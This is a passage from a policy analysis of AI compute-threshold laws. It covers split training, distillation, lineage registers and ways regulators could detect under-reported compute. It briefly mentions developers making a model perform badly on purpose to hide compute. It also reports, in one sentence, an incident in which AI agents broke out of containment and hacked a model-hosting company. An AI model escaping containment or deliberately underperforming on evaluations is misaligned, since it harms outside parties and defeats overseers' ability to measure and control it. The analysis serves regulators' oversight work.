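But it would have caught fewer models than it seems to. The $5 million threshold counted only the cost of the final training run, not the cost of generating the training text. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that renting a chip as fast as an H100 costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At 40% utilisation, the student model in the example needs about 1.7 million chip-hours, which would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, so it would probably have fallen just short of the threshold. The duties also applied only to developers who had spent more than $100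 million in total on training frontier models, so a small company that distilled somebody else's model would not have had any.

The Center for Data Innovation mentions distillation together with other ways to derive a capable model cheaply, such as quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits) and pruning (removing some of the weights). A quantised or pruned model still contains weights from its parent, so a rule that follows weights assigns it the parent's compute. The same rule doesn't link a distilled student trained from scratch to its teacher, because the student inherits none of the teacher's weights.

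### Counting back to a fixed date

One proposal for international oversight of AI would count all the compute in a training run's causal history, back to September 2021. The total would include compute used to train the base model, any models that might have generated some of the training data, the models behind those, and so on. Inspectors would have to supervise any run above a first threshold. A run above a second, higher threshold would be forbidden unless an expert board approved its safety measures by a large majority and all participating countries agreed.

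With a fixed cut-off date of September 2021, a developer could stop tracing a run's inputs once every starting value was either random or came from data that provably existed before then. The date is sensible because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and older text contains little written by language models.

The proposal would also weight operations by number format. An 8-bit multiplication counts as 1 standard FLOP, a 16-bit one as 1.2 and one common kind of 4-bit multiplication as 0.7. The weights are open to negotiation, but they can determine whether a developer passes a threshold. If the developer in the example trained in 8-bit format, its 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ standard FLOP. In 16-bit format they count as 1.15 × 10²⁶, so the developer passes the threshold before the second company adds any compute.

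This rule is in principle the hardest to evade, because a new company, model or data set does not reset the count. But it would now cover almost everyone who trains on recent web pages, because developers must count all the compute behind any large chatbot that might have written some of the text. A developer could avoid this only by giving up more than five years of data or proving that no model wrote any of the newer text.

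The cut-off could work better if it applied only to data that a developer deliberately generates or buys, because the developer knows where that data came from. The rule would then still cover in-house teacher models but exempt ordinary web text.

### Counting a whole project

Casper and colleagues start from the developer's project instead of the model's ancestry. Their seven principles for an accounting standard are:

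1. Count all the technical costs and compute that the developer spends on a project.
2. Leave out what others spent on resources that are freely available.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates.
5. Require an itemised report that somebody can audit.
6. Use separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update thresholds and standards regularly, for example every three or six months.

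The first two principles depend on who paid for an ancestor in the graph, not on whether it connects through weights or outputs. Casper and colleagues exclude free resources partly because nobody can reliably find out what went into them and partly because everyone else can use them too.

Treating formal partners as one developer also prevents them from splitting training by having one company train a model halfway and publish the checkpoint for the other to download for free and finish training. But the rule only works if the partners have an agreement that someone can find. New York's "acting in concert" wording is broader because companies can act in concert without a contract, though a regulator would have to prove that they did.

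If the first developer in the example publishes its checkpoint and has no connection to the second company, the second company's total under these principles is only 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That may be fair to the company, but the total is a poor measure of what the model can do. Casper and colleagues note that regulators may want special rules for open models that have already passed a threshold, but leave those rules to others.

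Itemised reporting is probably the most useful of the seven principles. A regulator that receives only a total can apply only the attribution rule used to calculate it. If the report lists each run, teacher model and data set separately, the regulator can recalculate the total under a different rule, or correct it after deciding an exemption was unjustified.

### Failed experiments

Developers also spend compute on models that are not ancestors of the released model. They test ideas on small models, abandon runs that go wrong, and sometimes train several versions and keep the best. Counting the compute for the released model and all its ancestors therefore still omits these tests, abandoned runs and discarded versions.

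The amounts are large. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

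Outsiders can make the comparison only because the two Chinese companies published their spending when they went public. The shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, and falls to about 12% without it.

These are also shares of spending, and experiments get less computation out of each dollar because chips sit idle between runs and after failures. If OpenAI's other work reached half the utilisation of its final runs, all of its research, including the final runs, would use about 5.7 times the computation of those runs, rather than the 10.4 times estimated from spending. Even at the lower ratio, a project with a final run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have used 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total. Many models whose final runs are far below the American threshold could therefore exceed it if experiments were counted.

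Casper and colleagues would count evaluations and discarded branches, since developers rely on both to get the model they want. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large AI companies, for recommending that developers leave discarded branches out. Their argument is strongest when a developer trains several versions and releases the best. If it trains four versions with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each, all four runs contribute to the released model. But that model is not four times as capable as one from a single run, so a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP overstates what the developer gained.

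General research is harder to assign. One experiment may improve every model a company makes for years, and counting its compute in full toward each one would make totals grow with the age of the company. Splitting the compute among models requires guessing how many will benefit. A workable rule would be to count only runs that were candidates for the same release. A developer could still describe a failed candidate as research, so developers should report large research runs as well as large candidate runs.

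One practical argument for counting everything is that a project total is closer to what an outsider can measure. A company with only one project could get close to the figure from its bills alone.

### What a lineage register would need

Except for counting only a model's own computation, every rule depends on information that somebody else holds. A public or confidential register could pass it on. Each model would have an entry, which for the second company's model might look like this:

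| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Fingerprint of the weights |
| Parent | Fingerprint of the developer's second checkpoint; link by weights |
| Own compute | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with the method and likely error |
| Ancestors | First training, 7.2 × 10²⁵; further training, 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Total along weights | 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Signature | Second company's, covering all of the above and the parent's entry |

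The identifier has to come from the weights because companies rename models, and different versions often share a name. But a fingerprint of the weights changes if somebody converts them to another number format, so each converted copy would need its own short entry, with the original as its parent and almost no added compute.

In a simple chain, the total is enough, because each company can add its own compute to the figure it received. But a company that averages the ten models that share a base also needs their lists of ancestors. With only the totals, it would count the base's compute ten times. With the lists, it can see that this is the same computation and count it once.

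A company that signs the parent model's entry along with its own creates a record of the compute figure it was given. If the parent's developer later changes that figure, the signatures will no longer match and the regulator can ask why. However, the signed figure could still be false, and a company could leave out a parent altogether. To check a claim that a model was trained from scratch, the regulator would need something like the training transcripts described earlier.

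Developers who consider their compute a trade secret could send the figures only to the regulator. The second company would then ask the regulator whether its planned 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take the model past the threshold, and the regulator would answer yes or no. The regulator would have to limit such questions, because a company that could ask about many amounts would soon work out the total.

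None of the three state laws creates a register of this kind. The closest equivalent is a disclosure statement that New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to file. Developers renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and also whenever ownership of a frontier model changes. New York will publish a list of the developers who have filed, and can fine those who don't $1,000 a day. But the statement only has to include names, addresses, owners and contact details, so it identifies the company behind a model without listing the model's parents or its compute.

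Both states could ask large developers for more information without a new law, because their agencies decide what the statement must contain. New York's agency may also add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. A smaller modifier such as the second company would not have to file unless lawmakers extended the duty to it.

### Parents that are unknown, open or foreign

A register will always have gaps. If a company builds on a model whose compute nobody has published, a rule can treat the missing figure as zero, assume it is high, or require an estimate. The EU uses a strict substitute value when deciding who becomes a provider, while the state laws have no rule for this case.

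If a parent model's training compute is unknown, a regulator could first ask the company using it for an estimate, and assume a high figure only if the company cannot support an estimate. Counting the unknown compute as zero would reward companies for not asking about it. Assuming that it is above the threshold would push companies towards models with published figures, which would give original developers a reason to publish, but it would be harsh on companies that use a model whose developer has closed down. An estimate is often possible because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters. By the usual formula, a model with 200 billion parameters passes 10²⁶ FLOP only if its developer trained it on more than 83 trillion tokens, so anything the developer has said about its data may be enough to settle the question.

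The original developer of an open-weight model cannot take responsibility for what happens to it later. *More on SB 53* raises this problem for California's law, which requires a frontier developer to publish a report before releasing a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. If an unrelated company modifies the model, the original developer may never hear of it, and the modifier may be uncooperative or anonymous. On the most natural reading, the company that releases the modified version must report, but only if it is a frontier developer. Most modifiers aren't, so often nobody would have to report.

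A regulator can demand less information when the parent model's developer is abroad. New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A foreign developer that only posts its weights online might argue that the law does not apply to it. The compute it used can still count towards the total for a model that an American company builds from those weights, but that company may have no way to obtain the figure. Cursor was in roughly this position when it built Composer 2 on a Chinese model, though one of its employees was able to say what share of the compute came from the base model.

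When a regulator cannot reach the parent model's developer, the company that last trained the model is usually the only one it can hold responsible. That company knows which weights it started from and decides whether to release the result. These are reasons to give it the duty to report, even if it did little of the training.

Selling a finished model raises a similar problem. Under New York's original law, a buyer who acquired all rights to a frontier model took over the seller's duties. The amended law has no such clause. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a company that only buys one is not covered by the definition.

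### The burden on small modifiers

Making the last company responsible could put the burden on a tiny one. Anyone who spends a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP produces another model above the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation calls the effect of overly broad definitions a compliance tax. It cites Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and each open one could have thousands of modified versions.

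The burden on each company would be lighter than this suggests, because the state laws reserve their heaviest duties for large developers. A small modifier that counted as a frontier developer in Illinois would have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and supported languages. It would also have to report serious incidents, normally within 72 hours, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a safety framework or an outside audit. Even these duties would be a lot for a hobbyist, and a regulator would gain little from thousands of nearly identical reports. Casper and colleagues mention the option of regulating families of similar models instead, so that one set of documents could cover many small variants.

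Another solution is to set a minimum amount of added compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a second threshold for companies that developed a covered model further, which was 3 × 10²⁵ operations according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A fixed minimum is easy to apply because a modifier only has to know whether its base model is covered and how much compute it plans to use. It would have exempted almost all ordinary fine-tuning. But it would also have let four companies in a row add a total of almost 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to a model, more than doubling the compute behind it, while each stayed below the minimum.

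Any minimum leaves room for such a chain of modifications, each below the minimum. A register would at least make the chain visible if every modifier above a very low limit had to file an entry, with further obligations only for those above the higher minimum. The regulator could then see when the total was approaching a threshold and decide which company to contact. Filing would take a small modifier little work, since the company knows which checkpoint it downloaded and can estimate its own compute from its cloud bill.

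## Catching a model whose compute count is too low

A regulator that can't collect every record can still test whether a reported compute total is plausible. It can compare estimates that should agree, or check whether the model performs better than its declared compute would predict. Lawmakers can also base duties on something other than compute.

### Comparing the two estimates

Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between the hardware estimate and the parameter estimate as evidence of non-compliance.

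The Commission's 30% tolerance implies a much lower limit. If one estimate is 30% too high and the other 30% too low, they differ by a factor of 1.3 / 0.7, or about 1.86. Any wider gap means that at least one estimate misses the Commission's standard. That doesn't prove misreporting, because honest estimates can be this far apart. The average gap of 1.4 across 23 models had a spread of ±0.68, and Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by up to a factor of two. Those comparisons relied on details that developers had made public, and a provider with its own logs should produce closer estimates. A gap above two is therefore a good reason to ask for the inputs to both formulas, and a gap of ten is very hard to explain as an honest error.

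Neither limit catches a modest omission. Suppose the parameter estimate for the three-stage example covers all the training, while the hardware records cover only the first stage. The two figures are 1.08 × 10²⁶ and 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a gap of 1.5, which is close to the average for honestly reported models. One estimate would have to omit half the compute to produce a gap of two and 90% to produce a gap of ten, but omitting 7.4% is enough to bring this model below the American threshold.

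A third figure from another source helps if the provider left the same work out of both estimates. EU providers must document training time and energy consumption. The 20,000 H100s in the example would use about 50 gigawatt-hours in 105 days. If the provider reported that much energy but only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its chips would have run at about 11% of peak speed, well below the usual 20% to 60%. The regulator could then ask what else the chips were doing. The provider could falsify the energy figure too, but that figure could be checked against the electricity company's bills.

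When the two estimates differ, Erben and colleagues recommend using their harmonic mean, which is lower than their ordinary average. In a close case, this choice can decide whether a model crosses the EU threshold. For example, estimates of 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP differ by a factor of 1.4, which is typical. Their ordinary average is 1.03 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, and their harmonic mean is 9.95 × 10²⁴, just below it. A regulator worried about missing compute would do better to start from the higher estimate and let the provider explain the difference.

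### Models that perform too well for their compute

Erben and colleagues show how performance scales with compute across 231 language models, and suggest using this trend to infer a model's compute from its performance. The regulator would need no trade secrets, and could use the method to spot-check models that providers declare to be well below a threshold.

In its simplest form, a scaling law says that

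L = (k / C)^α

where L is the model's average prediction error, C its training compute, and k and α are constants fitted to earlier models. Solving for compute gives

C = k × L^(−1/α)

Because α is small, a slight change in L corresponds to a large change in C. If α is 0.05, an error 1% lower than expected implies 22% more compute, and an error 5% lower implies 2.8 times as much. The constants therefore have to be very accurate, but they come from models trained with older methods.

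More efficient training makes this worse. Seferis and Fist cite a rate at which the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an honest developer's model trained today with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP might match one that took 1.2 × 10²⁵ a year ago. A regulator comparing it with last year's models would suspect the developer of hiding two thirds of its compute and secretly passing the EU threshold. After two years without new comparison models, the error would be ninefold.

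The regulator can't just divide its compute estimate by three each year either. Erben and colleagues note that measuring efficiency at the frontier is prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly. A company that has just made a breakthrough looks the same as one that is under-reporting, while a company with inefficient training methods could hide a good deal of compute and still look average.

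Benchmark scores are also an unreliable measure of training compute. A model can score higher by thinking for longer about each question, which takes no extra training. Practice on similar questions also raises scores, and a developer hiding compute can make its model do badly on purpose.

An outlier may also result from honest accounting under a rule that leaves out some of the compute. The distilled student in the earlier example has a declared total of at most 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although its teacher took 1.08 × 10²⁶. Even if the student performs unusually well, its developer may still have reported every operation that the rule requires. A low count is therefore not itself evidence of evasion, and a regulator that finds an outlier should first ask for the training records and the names of any teachers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests channels through which large developers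 would report known attempts to distil their models without permission. Such reports could explain some outliers that the students' developers will not explain themselves.

### Triggers that do not depend on the count

A low compute total matters less if a law can cover the model or developer on other grounds. The table shows how the main alternatives apply to each kind of split training.

| Trigger | Split between periods, accounts or cloud companies | Work on unrecorded chips | Split between independent companies | Distillation |
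|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation | Works | Works | Works, if the Commission can identify a provider | Works if the student rivals the most advanced models |
| Developer's revenue | Works | Works | Fails if each company is small | Works if the student's developer is large |
| Developer's yearly spending | Works within one year | Works if the accounts are honest | Fails if each company is small | Works if one company pays for both models |
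| Capability evaluation | Works | Works | Works | Works |

These entries are for a trigger that applies on its own. If a law also requires a model to pass a compute threshold, a low count can still keep the developer outside the law.

The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission assesses the finished model, so how the developer divided the training makes no difference.

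Designation reverses the burden of proof that applies above the compute threshold. The Commission itself has to notice the model and make the case for designating it, probably after release. If the model came from a chain of small modifications, the Commission would also have to decide which company is the provider.

The comparison with the most advanced models also makes a model with fixed abilities harder to designate as those models improve, even if it is just as dangerous as before.

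California's $500 million revenue test can't catch a company whose compute count is too low, even though revenue doesn't depend on how a company logs its chips. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the test applies only to companies that already count as frontier developers.

A Michigan bill would drop the compute threshold. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, it covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, the developer's two stages in the running example would cost between $100 million and $200 million, so the bill would probably cover the developer if both fell within one year. If they fell in separate years, they would cost about $76 million and $25 million at the lower price,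 and the developer would stay below the limit in both, so a yearly spending test has the same weakness as any other count that resets. The second company would spend $13 million to $25 million on its reinforcement learning, so the bill would not cover it unless it also spent heavily on other models.

Erben and colleagues consider cost thresholds workable but see little advantage in them, because nobody has settled whether to include salaries and experiments. Prices also change. They put the cost of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million and cite an estimate that computing gets 1.35 times cheaper each year. At that rate, $7 million would buy almost 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP after three years, so a fixed dollar limit would allow more compute every year.

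**Capability evaluations.** Testing a model, including a distilled or merged one, gives evidence of what it can do regardless of who trained it, when and on which chips. This makes evaluation the only trigger in the table that works for every kind of splitting, at least in principle. Besides the drawback of timing, tests can miss abilities that evaluators don't know how to bring out. Erben and colleagues suggest combining several benchmarks into one score, which would make it harder to manipulate the result through any one of them.

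California may move in this direction. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Testing during training would partly answer the timing objection. If the baseline applied to every company, none could avoid it by keeping its compute total low. However, these are only recommendations, and testing every small modifier would take a lot of work.

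The same recommendations would expand incident reporting, another trigger that could apply whatever a model's compute. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported in September that the state did not think one serious case met SB 53's reporting threshold. In that case, OpenAI's agents had broken out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An incident trigger works only after something has gone wrong, and only if the law defines an incident broadly enough.

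### The 2026 dispute over 10²⁵ FLOP

In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed US federal rules for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. Anthropic added that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

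Anthropic's earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, mentioned revenue of around $100 million as one possible cut-off, so the newer version exempts more companies by revenue. Its compute threshold is the same as the EU's and a tenth of the one in the state laws.

In October, a draft bill based on the framework leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as calling the draft "a translation of those ideas into legislative language". Cimino said Anthropic had shared it with a small number of congressional offices.

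David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the threshold in a post on X headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?". In the opening, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he also argued that large laboratories can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than smaller rivals. The EconoTimes article puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

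Some safety advocates, by contrast, complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their complaint and Anthropic's promise to revise the draft.

The worry about cost is reasonable for a rule based only on compute. It is a much weaker objection to the June framework, which exempts a start-up that trains one model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP until it also passes the revenue or spending limit. But Sacks wrote "eventually", and successful start-ups grow. A company that sells an AI product could pass $500 million in revenue, fine-tune somebody else's large model and then be covered. That depends on whose computation counts towards its model, which the framework's scope provisions don't settle.

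Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Such models would not be "frontier models" under California's definition, regardless of their capabilities. His statement counts against raising the threshold towards 10²⁷, which the question in Sacks's heading might suggest doing. But a few of the models may have taken more compute, and those could be the most capable ones. A single model above the threshold is also enough to make its developer a frontier developer in California.

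A low compute total can result from efficient training or from a counting rule that leaves out teacher models or discarded runs, so McCandlish's figure is not an admission that Anthropic got round the law. An outsider would need an itemised account of each model's compute to tell these causes apart.

### Dropping compute thresholds or keeping them as a first filter

The Center for Data Innovation finds no strong technical basis for the existing thresholds. No model on the market had reached 10²⁶ FLOP when the US government chose that threshold in 2023. Grok 3 was the first to reach it, in February 2025. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computation when they answer questions, which a training threshold doesn't count. Two models with identical abilities can therefore fall under different rules. The Center wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation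 develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

The number of models a threshold will cover is also hard to predict. Erben and colleagues forecast how many would pass 10²⁵ FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their forecasts ranged from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide a range for an authority to plan its hiring sensibly.

The ease of splitting strengthens the case for dropping compute thresholds. If a developer can stay below the threshold by moving a few per cent of its training elsewhere, the rule may mostly burden companies that count honestly. A revenue or spending test could be enough, since a company that earns $500 million a year from its own large models has very probably trained one with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But the compute condition is still useful alongside such a test, because it exempts large companies that sell AI products without training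 large models.

The best argument for keeping a compute threshold is still that it gives a warning before the model exists, whereas designation and most evaluations come later. Erben and colleagues would use the threshold only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for a closer look, and leave smaller but dangerous ones to designation. Some errors are acceptable in such a filter, as long as falling below the threshold isn't treated as proof that a model is safe.

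To keep the list that short, they would raise the threshold as training runs grow, which means multiplying it by four to five each year on the trend they describe. If the Commission had done this since August 2025, the EU threshold would now be between 6 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have spared many ordinary models, but if McCandlish is right, it would also have brought the threshold close to the level that most of the year's Claude models did not reach. A rising threshold works well only until efficient models catch up with those that use the most compute.

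A low threshold combined with a test of company size seems a better filter. The first developer in the example has used 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would have to hide about 90% of its training to appear below 10²⁵. An omission that large is much more likely to show up as a gap between estimates, in an electricity bill or through a whistleblower. The size test would exempt small firms. It would also miss a chain of independent companies, each below the size limit, that together produce a very capable model. The Commission could designate such a model in the EU, but only after somebody had tested it or noticed what it could do.
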